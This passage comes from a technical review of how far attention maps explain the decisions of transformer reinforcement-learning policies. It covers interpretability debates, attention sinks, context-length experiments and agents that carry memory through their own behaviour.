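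Char and Schneider also trained policies with other kinds of heads, which gives an independent check on their interpretation. If attention was imitating exponential smoothing badly, replacing it with actual smoothing should improve performance. They scored the robot tasks on a scale where 0 is the performance of a policy without any history and 100 is that of a policy that can see both positions and velocities. Averaged over the eight tasks, attention alone scored 38.3 and exponential smoothing alone scored 66.8.

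The results for individual tasks complicate this:

| Robot | Velocities hidden: attention only | Velocities hidden: smoothing only | Positions hidden: attention only | Positions hidden: smoothing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 77.6 | 85.5 | −54.7 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 104.9 | 111.5 | 30.7 | 72.6 |
| Walker | 71.4 | 76.6 | 14.9 | 68.3 |
| Ant | 63.2 | 64.7 | −1.8 | 4.6 |

With velocities hidden, the two kinds of policy score within about eight points of each other, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, including the difference on the half-cheetah task in the main published example. Nearly all of the average gap comes from the tasks with positions hidden. On the half-cheetah task in that group, the attention-only policy did much worse than a policy with no memory. The researchers describe the attention patterns in the same way for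 all eight tasks, so the description doesn't explain why the attention-only policy nearly matched the other in some tasks and did much worse in others. They suspect that attention heads made training unstable on the half-cheetah task with positions hidden. If so, attention maps of the finished policy couldn't reveal the problem.

### Information without a visible source

*Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) gives attention a central role but plots no attention weights from a trained agent. The attention maps in its diagrams only illustrate the design. The agent, TrMRL, has to work out which of many related tasks it is facing from its recent states, actions and rewards. In one family of tasks, a robot must run at a target speed that the agent isn't told.

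Melo plots the network's internal vectors instead. The vectors for single timesteps form clusters by target speed, and the cluster for a speed of 1.0 lies between those for 0.5 and 1.5. In a second test, Melo used linear regression to predict the trained policy's actions from each layer's vectors. The error fell from layer to layer, so the information needed to choose an action is easier to extract from later layers. Neither test shows which timesteps that information came from. The clusters exist before attention has combined information across timesteps, since each clustered vector encodes only one.

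It would be hard to tell from an attention map whether TrMRL attends to the right timesteps. The reward depends on the difference between the robot's speed and the target speed, so every timestep carries some information about the target. An agent could do well by attending evenly to the recent past or by concentrating on any few steps within it.

In other designs the cue has a known source, but the agent no longer attends to it directly. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov et al., 2023) extended the Decision Transformer with memory vectors that carry information between segments of a trajectory. The network, RATE, places a copy of these vectors at each end of a segment. Tokens in the segment can read from the first copy, and the network updates the second. Another attention module then compares the old and new vectors and controls how much of the old memory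 the network keeps.

Cherepanov and colleagues compared attention maps of RATE and a Decision Transformer on a T-maze with an eight-step corridor. RATE processes the episode in three segments of three steps, so the last segment's observations do not include the cue from the first step. The researchers interpret RATE's map as evidence that the memory vectors preserve the cue until the agent needs it.

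A large weight on a memory vector shows that a token reads from memory, but not that the memory contains the cue, because the vector's content depends on what the network wrote there earlier in the episode. An agent with this kind of memory can succeed without attending directly to the original cue when it makes its decision, so a researcher who checked only the cue's column in the attention map would wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten it.

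The Decision Transformer's map is harder to interpret and is poor evidence about how the model forgets, because the paper describes the map in conflicting ways. According to the caption, the model was trained on full eight-step trajectories, which would keep the cue in its window. According to one passage, the model attends to the cue when the cue fits in the window, but another passage describes the same map as showing that the model focuses on recent tokens and loses the cue.

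The paper has better evidence that RATE depends on a cue in another task, ViZDoom-Two-Colors. The agent sees a red or green pillar early in the episode and must later collect items of the same colour. When the researchers removed the pillar, RATE's return fell. Unlike the attention maps, this experiment measures how changing the agent's history affects its behaviour. It shows that RATE used the pillar, but the colour could have travelled through the memory vectors or through stored activations from earlier segments, which RATE also reuses.

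## What attention weights can show in principle

An attention map shows what a policy attends to, but unlike the experiment with the pillar, it doesn't test whether the policy depends on it. In 2019, language researchers began to debate whether attention weights alone can ever explain an output. They worked mostly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a summary as they go. An attention layer then combined the resulting vectors into one. Because this layer had only one head and came directly before the output, its weights should have been easier to interpret than those of a policy with 16 heads in four layers.

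### Different weights, same prediction

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. If different weights lead to the same prediction, a map of those weights would explain it equally well.

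They compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and with leave-one-out tests, which measure how much it changes when the word is deleted. To compare how the measures ranked words, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent network, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts from sports newsgroups. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

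The correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. A possible reason is that in a recurrent network, the vector at the word "film" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. Tokens entering a policy's first attention layer resemble the separately processed words, while those entering later layers already contain information from other tokens. First-layer maps should therefore be more trustworthy, though Jain and Wallace didn't test transformers.

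Jain and Wallace shuffled the learned attention weights at random, and searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. One network gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, and put a high weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same score. Random shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

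Attention weights add up to 1, so if every token has the same value vector, the output is that vector whatever the weights are. A recurrent network that has already spread the negative verdict over many positions comes close to this case, as does a policy looking at a run of nearly identical frames. A sharp peak at step 20 may then be no more informative than one at step 21.

### Removing the most heavily weighted items

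In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever earlier layers have done to those vectors. They set one item's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the network to see whether it chose a different class. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink to a size that did not occur in training.

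"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) mainly tested text classifiers whose attention layer combined the sentences of a document. The tests compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing one at random. Across four datasets, neither removal changed the classifier's decision in 84% to 90% of cases. In roughly 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not, while the reverse was much rarer. The weights therefore carried some information, but removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually left the decision unchanged, even though most of these documents had ten or fewer sentences.

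Serrano and Smith's partial explanation is redundancy. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. The same problem arises in a policy's window. If a key stays in view for a dozen frames, removing one frame may change nothing, so a test on single frames could miss that the policy depends on having seen the key.

Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. Removing them in order of attention weight took fewer removals than a random order. But for 10 of the 16 models whose vectors already included context, ranking items by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention weights predict importance noisily and aren't a safe justification for any one decision.

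### The reply: which explanation, and compared with what?

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as a number that could be set freely. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, so a single trained network may not be able to produce all of those alternatives. A fairer test is to train a complete second network to match the first one's predictions on the whole dataset while keeping its attention weights as different as possible.

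They also argued that if a classifier does equally well with the same weight on every word, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. In another test, they transferred learned weights to a simpler network that processes words separately. If the learned weights help that network more than alternative weights do, they contain information about the words that isn't specific to the original network. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones.

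The dispute also depended on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a faithful one accurately describes what the network did. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the definition used. The household agent's attention to an earlier view of the microwave is a plausible explanation of where it went next, but that isn't evidence that the agent would have gone elsewhere without that frame.

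Wiegreffe and Pinter refute the blanket claim that attention is no explanation, but they don't show that any particular attention map is faithful. If shuffling a network's attention weights doesn't change its output, those weights did not determine that output, even if no trained network would have produced the shuffled version. This is the relevant result for someone who wants to know why an agent turned left.

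### Where the debate stood in 2026

In later work, the answer depended on the task and on training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the experiment with a complete adversarial network. The method produced different attention weights for text classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative weights may be less common when a task requires finding one particular piece of information, as many memory tasks for agents do.

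*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a second training objective, predicting hidden words. This made it harder, on nearly all the datasets, to find different attention weights that preserved the predictions. On the newsgroup task, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 14 points for the ordinary network and 66 points for the network with the extra objective. Two classifiers with similar scores before shuffling can therefore depend on their attention weights to very different degrees, and a map of either one's weights would not show this.

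Attention can miss a cue even when that cue is known to determine the answer. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification problems in which the answer depends on one small segment of the input, the closest counterpart to a beacon or key in a reinforcement learning task. They showed that ordinary training can produce accurate networks whose attention fails to pick out that segment. Training methods that encourage attention to concentrate on a few segments helped.

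Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the resulting view that attention maps are useful for generating hypotheses, but that testing them requires intervention, a deliberate change to part of the running network. A faithful explanation should correctly predict that removing the components it identifies as important will hurt performance and that removing the rest won't. They add that redundancy complicates this standard because, if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect on performance, but removing both may severely hurt it.

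### Value vectors and mixing across layers

A token with a higher attention weight can contribute less to the output than one with a lower weight, because value vectors differ in length. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. In an attention map, the first token has nine times the weight of the second, but the second contributes more than five times as much.

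Plotting these products would fix this example but wouldn't measure influence on the action. The head's output matrix can stretch or shrink each contribution, and two large contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions. A contribution may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

Measurements within a single layer also cannot show how information mixes across layers, because information can reach a token in stages, through the positions in between. In a network with two attention layers and a causal mask, information from the first of 10 tokens can reach the last token by 10 routes, one through each position, including routes where it stays in place for a layer. Information that starts at the last token has only one route. With three layers, the first token has 55 routes and the last still has one. An attention map of the top layer shows only the final step of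 each route.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes this asymmetry as a source of bias towards early tokens. Lee also cites a result that if two sequences differ only in their last token, the vectors computed at that position can become nearly identical as the sequences grow, because the shared earlier tokens outweigh the difference. In a policy, that last token often represents the current state. The residual stream slows this loss by carrying the state's own vector forward, and policies usually have shorter context windows than language models. The effect is therefore worth checking for in a policy, but there is no reason yet to assume that it happens.

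### Attention sinks

A head can put its weight on an attention sink when nothing in the window is useful to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently receives the highest weight in 98% of heads. The survey also reports sinks in image models, usually on uninformative patches of background.

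The first token is a convenient sink under a causal mask because every later token can attend to it. Lee cites work showing that sink tokens develop small value vectors, so attention to them adds little to the output. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of nearly zero therefore in effect switches the head off.

Sinks are a particular problem for T-mazes because the sign that the agent must remember is in its first observation, where a sink is likely to form. A strong first column could therefore reflect memory, a sink or both. Moving the sign to a later step would help to separate them, since a sink tied to the first position can't explain a column that moves with the sign. The beacons in the Deep Transformer Q-Network grid world already provide some of this evidence, because the agents found them at different steps and attention shifted to match.

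Methods from language models need adjusting before researchers apply them to policies. For example, Su and colleagues describe a criterion that adds up the attention each token receives and calls the token a sink if its total is many times the average, such as 1,000 times. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no token in a window of 60 can have a total above 60. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore miss even the most extreme sink in a policy with that window.

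Removing a sink can also give a misleading result. Suppose a sink has weight 0.9 and a zero value vector, and the only other token has weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The head's output then has length 0.5. Serrano and Smith's procedure would remove the sink and rescale the other weight to 1, which makes the output ten times longer. The prediction may change drastically even though the sink contained no information. Changing only the colour of a remembered sign avoids this problem.

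Researchers have looked for attention sinks in a robot policy by intervening on its attention, and the Sink KV technique builds one into a policy. Later sections cover both.

### What window length does to a map

Longer windows spread attention out even if a head's scores stay the same, and the effect can be large. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 4 and all the others have a score of 0. In a window of n tokens, the relevant one gets a weight of

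e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1)

where e⁴ is about 54.6. The weight falls steeply as the window grows:

| Tokens in the window | Weight on the relevant token | Weight as a multiple of an even share | Score needed for a weight of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 36 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 52 | 8.7 |

The head is the same in every row, but its map shows attention concentrated on one event in the short window and 95% of the weight spread over the other tokens in the longest. If weights below 0.2 were hidden, as in the Deep Transformer Q-Network maps, the relevant token would disappear from the map once the window exceeded 219 tokens, or 73 timesteps for a Decision Transformer.

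Dividing by an even share doesn't fix the comparison, because the same head then appears to become *more* focused in longer windows, going from 8.6 times an even share to 52 times. It is safer to compare the difference between two tokens' scores, which doesn't depend on how many other tokens are present. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' weights, so a researcher can calculate it from a map that gives exact values.

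When a longer window lowers the relevant token's weight, that token's contribution also shrinks. How much this matters depends on the other tokens' value vectors. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1, and that in a window of 1,000 tokens the relevant one has a weight of 0.05 and the others share the rest equally. If the others' value vectors all point the same way, their combined contribution has a length of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the relevant token. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined contribution has a length of only about 0.03, which is less than the relevant token's.

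Comparing policies trained on different window lengths adds another complication, because training can change the scores. A policy trained on a long window might learn a score of 8.7 for the relevant token, which would make its map look as sharp as the one from the window of 10. Differences between two such maps therefore reflect both window length and what each policy learned, so a more diffuse map from the longer window is weak evidence that the extra history distracted the policy. Truncating the window at test time avoids this problem, because a researcher can compare one policy's scores for the same tokens at each length.

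### Attention as a learning algorithm

An attention map is more informative when a theory predicts its pattern in advance. Some recent predictions come from research on in-context reinforcement learning, where an agent with fixed parameters adapts to a new task using the history in its context window. Researchers treat the network's layers as steps of a known learning algorithm and derive what attention would have to do to carry out those steps.

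The algorithm in question is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state, meaning the expected discounted return from it. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes an error:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

where v is the current estimate and γ the discount factor. If v(s) is 2, the reward is 1, v(s′) is 3 and γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7. The state turned out better than expected, so the algorithm raises v(s) by a fraction of 1.7.

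*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can carry out a version of this update. The input has one token per transition. For a given state, each layer sums the errors of all transitions in the window, weighting each by how similar its starting state is to the given state. The attention weights are these similarities, and the value vectors supply the errors. Each layer performs one round of updates, so a deeper network computes a better estimate.

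This predicts that each state in the map should attend mainly to past visits to itself. The proof that the estimates converge requires the share of weight that a state puts on its own visits to exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 95% when γ is 0.9. Xie and colleagues call such attention diagonal because it fills the diagonal of a table with states as both rows and columns. In a map over timesteps, it would appear as marks wherever the agent returned to a state. This pattern would also persist better in a longer window than attention to a single cue, since a recurring state adds relevant tokens along with irrelevant ones.

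Xie and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem for value estimation. Attention became increasingly diagonal as the learned matrices grew closer to the constructed ones. The value matrix gave positive signs to the reward and the next state's discounted value, and a negative sign to the current state's value, as in the formula for δ. These signs emerged only after attention had become fairly diagonal. The published matrices, averaged over five runs, come from the point in training when they best matched the constructed ones.

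The interpretation depends on the match in the value matrix, because a network that averaged the immediate rewards from similar states could have the same attention map. Only the value matrix distinguishes that simpler calculation from temporal-difference learning.

The result also depends on strong simplifications. The proofs assume a finite set of states that all appear in the window, and they cover only value estimation under a fixed policy. To show that training can favour the constructed parameters, Xie and colleagues also assume that all layers share parameters, most of which are fixed at zero. Under those conditions, the construction is one of the best solutions, though not necessarily the only one, in the limit of long windows and many layers.

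*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the theory from estimating values to improving behaviour. The network receives a trajectory and the current parameters of a small value function, and outputs updated parameters. The agent uses these to collect a new trajectory, and the process repeats. Liang and Lai constructed weights that carry out SARSA, a temporal-difference method for estimating the values of actions, and actor-critic learning, which updates a policy and a value function together.

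The network was trained on 5,000 random problems with nine states and four actions, and the relevant blocks of its matrices reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction. On 100 new problems, its returns closely tracked those of the algorithm it had learned from. However, training directly rewarded the network for reproducing that algorithm's updates, and convergence is guaranteed only if training starts close to a solution. The network also has a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, and a version with one softmax head did not match the original algorithm.

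The two constructions would produce different attention maps, so failing to find one pattern doesn't rule out temporal-difference learning. In Xie and colleagues' network, attention measures the similarity of states and the value vectors carry the errors, so the map would highlight earlier visits to the same state. In Liang and Lai's SARSA network, multiplying out the matrices shows that the attention score of each transition equals its error δ, while the value vector carries the features of the state and action. That map would highlight surprising transitions, with negative scores for disappointing ones.

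### Attention to a target in path planning

A simpler prediction concerns an agent that must reach a goal. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) modelled planning as finding a path through a network of 100 nodes. A transformer with one layer and one head receives the start and target nodes, followed by the path so far, and chooses the next node. A good choice depends only on the target and the current node. Their theory assumes that the transformer's output also depends only on these two nodes, and they used attention maps to check this assumption.

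The transformer first learned to imitate example paths and then continued with reinforcement learning. During imitation, attention to the target peaked early and then declined, though it remained the largest share. The researchers suspect that overfitting caused the decline. Under Q-learning, which learns the value of each possible move, attention to the target rose throughout training and ended above 95%. Attention to the target also rose under policy gradient, which directly increases the probability of successful paths. These figures are averages over the example paths and cover only the first eight positions, since most paths were short.

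The model's success at the task is evidence that the target token's column is not an attention sink, though it looks much like one because the target always occupies the second position. The model can't reliably reach different targets without knowing which one it has been given, and on most of the path only the target token provides that information.

The assumption that attention falls entirely on the target is built into Wang and colleagues' more detailed theory, so the 95% figure supports a premise and doesn't confirm a derived result. Their analysis of that simplified network does show what the map leaves out. With rewards for each step, the score for moving from node j to node k on the way to target i settles at

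A(j,k) + R(i,k) − 1

where A(j,k) is 1 if an edge leads from j to k, and R(i,k) is 1 if the target can be reached from k. A neighbour that leads to the target scores 1, a node that meets only one of the conditions scores 0, and a node that meets neither scores −1.

Attention supplies only the second term. The first comes from the current node, whose vector reaches the output through the residual connection and the feed-forward network without needing any attention weight. The attention map shows almost no weight on the current node, even though the model needs that node's vector to determine which moves are possible.

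## Experiments that vary the context length

Researchers often use attention maps to explain why a policy performs better with a longer context window. They usually measure the difference in performance by training a separate policy for each context length K. However, a longer window can help for reasons unrelated to memory, and a policy with a very short window can sometimes act on information that left the window long ago.

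### The Atari comparison

For the Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues compared long windows with K = 1 on recordings of four Atari games. They also trained the same network with the long window but without returns-to-go. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. The table gives the mean and spread over three training runs:

| Game | K = 1 | K = 30 (50 for Pong) | Long window, no return-to-go |
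|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 73.9 ± 10 | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 13.6 ± 11.3 | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

The longer window made a large difference in Breakout and Pong, but no difference beyond the noise in Qbert. In Seaquest it quadrupled the score, but both scores are close to random play. The Pong experiment with K = 1 is also worth repeating, because the same paper reports an identical score and spread, 2.5 ± 0.2, for another Pong experiment in which the network imitated only the best tenth of the recordings. The match may be a coincidence.

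Partial observability does not obviously explain these gaps. Each state token contains the last four frames, even when K = 1, so the input always shows which way the ball is moving. Chen and colleagues note that researchers generally consider one such state enough, and Ni and colleagues describe Atari as a benchmark that requires very little memory.

In the last column, the network without the return-to-go outscored the single-step Decision Transformer in every game, though only within the noise in Qbert. This makes the result more puzzling, because the return-to-go is the Decision Transformer's distinctive input. On these recordings, removing the history lowered scores more than removing the return-to-go.

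### Identifying the policy behind the recordings

Chen and colleagues suspect that context helps the network identify the policy it is imitating. The recordings come from an agent that was still learning, so they mix clumsy early play with skilled late play. Suppose that in some situation the early versions of the agent moved left, the late versions moved right, and each produced half of the data. A network that sees only the current state can do no better than give each move a probability of one half. If it also sees the previous 30 steps, and they reveal which version was playing, it can predict the move almost with certainty.

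This would also help when the policy runs, because its window then contains its own recent actions. If it has been playing like the skilled agent, those actions are evidence that it should continue to do so. It would use its history to stay consistent, even though the current screen contains everything it needs to choose a good move.

The return-to-go can provide some of the same information without any history. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers with K = 1, one with returns-to-go and one without, on recordings of robot arms. On a can-moving task, the success rate was 82.4% with returns-to-go and 44.0% without when the recordings came from many stages of a learning agent's training. When they came from a single skilled person, the rates were nearly equal, at 96.0% and 94.6%.

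If policy identification explains the Atari gaps, the return-to-go must identify the policy less well there. This is plausible because a return-to-go of 20 could belong to a weak player early in a game or a strong player near the end of one, and recent play would help to tell them apart. The hypothesis can be tested, because if it is right, a longer window should help less when all the recordings come from one policy.

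### When longer windows don't help

Bhargava and colleagues also varied the context length over a wider range. On D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, windows longer than one timestep brought no benefit. On Atari, performance rose until K reached 64 and then declined, which supports the finding that context helps there.

The D4RL tasks are fully observed, so a policy does not need memory. It is harder to say whether the result also counts against policy identification. Some of the recordings come from a single partly trained policy, while others mix policies from many stages of training. The hypothesis predicts a benefit only for the mixed recordings, but the published curve averages over all of them, which could hide a small gain on one kind. The return-to-go may also separate the policies well enough on its own.

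The Atari curve averages over four selections of data, which range from the agent's whole training to only its last stages. If context helps through policy identification, it should help most with the widest selection and least with the narrowest. Separate curves for the four selections would test this directly.

Averaging over games is also a problem because the scores differ so much in size. In Chen and colleagues' long-window results, Breakout accounts for 68% of the sum over the four games and Seaquest for less than 1%. If the scores in the 2023 study have similar proportions, the peak at 64 mostly reflects Breakout.

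Bhargava and colleagues think the decline beyond 64 probably comes from overfitting to particular trajectories. Single game states recur often in the recordings, but a sequence of more than 64 states and actions rarely occurs twice. A network can therefore learn to recognise individual recordings and recall what happened next, which doesn't help in a new game. If this is the cause, the error on held-out recordings should rise with K while the error on the training recordings keeps falling. The decline alone doesn't show overfitting, because longer windows also dilute attention weights when scores stay the same, as calculated in an earlier section.

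### Context as an aid to training

A long window may also help a network learn something that it could later do without the window. The clearest example comes from Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*. Takagi trained Decision Transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on recordings of three simulated robots. Some networks started from random parameters and others from the parameters that GPT-2 had learned from text. Scores are normalised so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert:

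| Robot | Random start, K = 20 | Random start, K = 1 | Pre-trained, K = 20 | Pre-trained, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.7 | −0.2 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 48.6 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 47.7 |
| Walker | 71.0 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 69.0 |

Context made little difference except on the hopper task, where the randomly initialised network learned nothing without it. That network probably failed to find a good solution during training, and a longer window somehow made one easier to find. A need for memory can't explain the failure, because the pre-trained network had the highest hopper score in the table with the same single timestep. Policy identification can't explain it either, since all of these recordings come from a single policy.

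The failure may be specific to this network or even to this run. GPT-2 has 12 layers, while Bhargava and colleagues used only three on D4RL and found that performance was not generally worse with K = 1. Takagi also warns that the analysis uses a single random seed.

Takagi suggests that training on text gives a network something equivalent to context. In a follow-up experiment on the hopper task, Takagi replaced one block of the randomly initialised network with the corresponding pre-trained block and again trained with K = 1. Eleven of the 12 possible replacements sped up learning. This shows that useful information is spread across most of the pre-trained blocks, but not that the information concerns context.

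The other evidence comes from attention distance, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by the attention weights. Takagi calculated this for each block and found that after four rounds of training it had hardly changed in most pre-trained blocks but had changed considerably in the random network. Takagi concludes that the pre-trained network kept a way of using context that it had learned from text. However, Takagi also found that the parameters of pre-trained networks change little during this kind of training, so attention distances would stay roughly the same whether or not they contributed to the network's success.

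A simpler explanation is that pre-trained parameters are a better starting point for optimisation, but this also has a problem. Takagi found that different training samples pulled the parameters in more conflicting directions in the pre-trained network than in the randomly initialised one, which normally makes training harder. The experiment shows that context can matter for learning even when it does not matter for choosing actions, but it does not identify the mechanism.

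### Memory length and credit assignment length

A long window can fail to help for another reason when an agent learns by trial and error. Ni and colleagues separate remembering an observation from credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. They define the credit assignment length as the smallest number of steps over which the best action brings more total reward than every worse action. Suppose one action brings rewards of 1, 0 and 0 over the next three steps, and another brings 0, 0 and 3. The second action is better, but its total is higher only when all three steps are counted, so the length is 3. A policy's credit assignment length is the longest in any situation that arises under it.

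Their two T-shaped mazes differ almost only in credit assignment length. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts where a sign indicates the correct goal and walks down a corridor of up to 1,499 steps to a junction. It loses a small amount of reward whenever it falls behind schedule, so any wrong move in the corridor reduces its reward immediately. The final turn is also rewarded immediately. The credit assignment length is therefore 1, although the agent has to remember the sign for the whole episode. A perfect agent earns 1.0, and the best agent without memory has to guess at the junction and earns 0.5 on average.

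In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start, and the agent must go there before heading right. This detour doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but it brings no benefit until the last step of the episode. The memory length is again the whole episode, and now the credit assignment length is too.

Ni and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, ten times on each version of the T-Maze. The context window always covered the entire episode. In the Passive T-Maze, transformers succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps, though transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100. Extra layers helped only up to about that length, and networks with four layers did no better than those with two.

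The transformers that failed could reach the junction, and in the passive version the same kind of network remembered a sign for much longer. They failed because they did not learn to go and look at the sign. If an agent never looks, the sign is never in its context window, so an attention map of its episode would show no attention to the sign even if its attention heads could have found it. Poor performance with a long window is therefore not evidence that attention failed to retrieve information from it.

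The passive result also supports an unusually direct interpretation of attention. The best transformer had only one layer, so later positions inside the network could not relay information about the sign. At the junction, the network had to attend directly to the first observation, unless the agent had somehow encoded the sign's message in its own movements.

These experiments varied the task and kept the context window as long as the episode, so they don't show what happens on a single task when the context length K changes. Their agents also learned from their own rewards. The Decision Transformer solved a version of Key-to-Door, a task with a long credit assignment length, but it learned from recorded episodes whose return-to-go tokens already indicated which ones would succeed.

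The result about memory is less clear in Passive Visual Match, a more visual task. The agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples for small rewards, and then has to choose the square of the same colour from three. When the memory length exceeded 120 steps, transformers chose correctly only slightly more often than LSTMs, and not much more than the one third expected from guessing. They still earned much higher returns because they collected more apples. Someone comparing only the returns could easily have attributed this improvement to memory.

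### Short windows with a second memory

*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) used the same task to test whether the window has to include the colour. Episodes lasted 780 steps, 750 of them in the apple room. The study compared an ordinary transformer whose window covered all 780 steps with a hybrid whose attention covered only the last 64.

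The hybrid also has a fast-weight memory, a matrix W of fixed size that it updates at every step. Each token produces a key k and a value v, as in ordinary attention, and the network changes the matrix by

W ← W + b(v − Wk)kᵀ

where b is a step size that the network computes from its input. The product Wk is what the memory currently returns for this key, so the update moves that answer towards the new value. If b is 1 and the key has length 1, reading the memory with the same key immediately afterwards returns exactly v. The matrix never grows, so new entries can disturb old ones, but nothing drops out simply because it is old. The hybrid's output is a weighted mixture of what it reads from this matrix and what it gets from attention.

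The full-window transformer did better than a network with only fast-weight memory, and the hybrid closed most of the gap. But Irie and colleagues trained each model three times, and the results varied widely between runs. Only one of the transformers settled at a success rate of 100%, and one of the hybrids stayed above 70%. The hybrid also had three layers and the transformer two, the depths that worked best for each.

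The hybrid's attention could not have carried the colour to the final decision by itself. With a window of 64, one layer can bring information forward by at most 63 steps, and three layers by 189. The colour disappears after step 15, and the agent chooses a square after step 765. The information must therefore have passed through the fast-weight memory or the agent's behaviour. As with RATE, an attention map of the final decision would have no column for the cue, whether or not the agent remembered it.

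A choice among three colours carries very little information, and a small memory can't replace a long window on every task. Irie and colleagues also trained language models with 340 million parameters and tested them on finding facts in a text. An ordinary transformer averaged 44.7% over three such tests, while a hybrid with a 64-token window averaged 19.8%. The hybrid reached 40.4% only with a 1,024-token window.

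### Cues stored in behaviour and timing

An agent can also keep information outside its network. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) report this in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, for a memory task from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent sees a key or a circle near the start of a maze and later has to choose the matching object. It sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it.

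Memory Navigation is a system that moves a pointer through a store of past observations and copies what it finds into a transformer's context. Its training began on a small maze with a context of 64 tokens and continued on a larger maze with a context of only 5. A transformer trained for comparison without any retrieval system solved the task, even though it should have had to guess because the cue leaves such a short context long before the agent has to choose.

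Videos of the trained agents show two ways of doing this. With a context of 5 tokens, the agent waited for a number of steps that depended on the cue. The network receives a positional encoding of the current time, so at the end the agent could infer from the delay which object it had seen. For example, suppose the walk takes 20 steps and the agent waits 4 steps only when it has seen a key. It then reaches the junction at step 24 after a key and at step 20 after a circle, and can choose correctly by checking the time.

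In another version, Strauss and colleagues removed all positional encodings and cut the context to 3 tokens. The agent could no longer tell the time, but depending on the cue, it turned to the right and back every two steps as it walked. A pattern that repeats every two steps always fits into a window of three, so the agent's recent views showed which pattern it was following. It could continue the pattern by copying what it had just done, then use it at the junction to determine which object to choose.

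The same principle applies to copying the last answer in the Repeat First task, but that task requires the repetition. In the maze, training produced a code that nobody had designed. The agent's actions changed what it saw next, and those observations carried the cue forward a few steps at a time.

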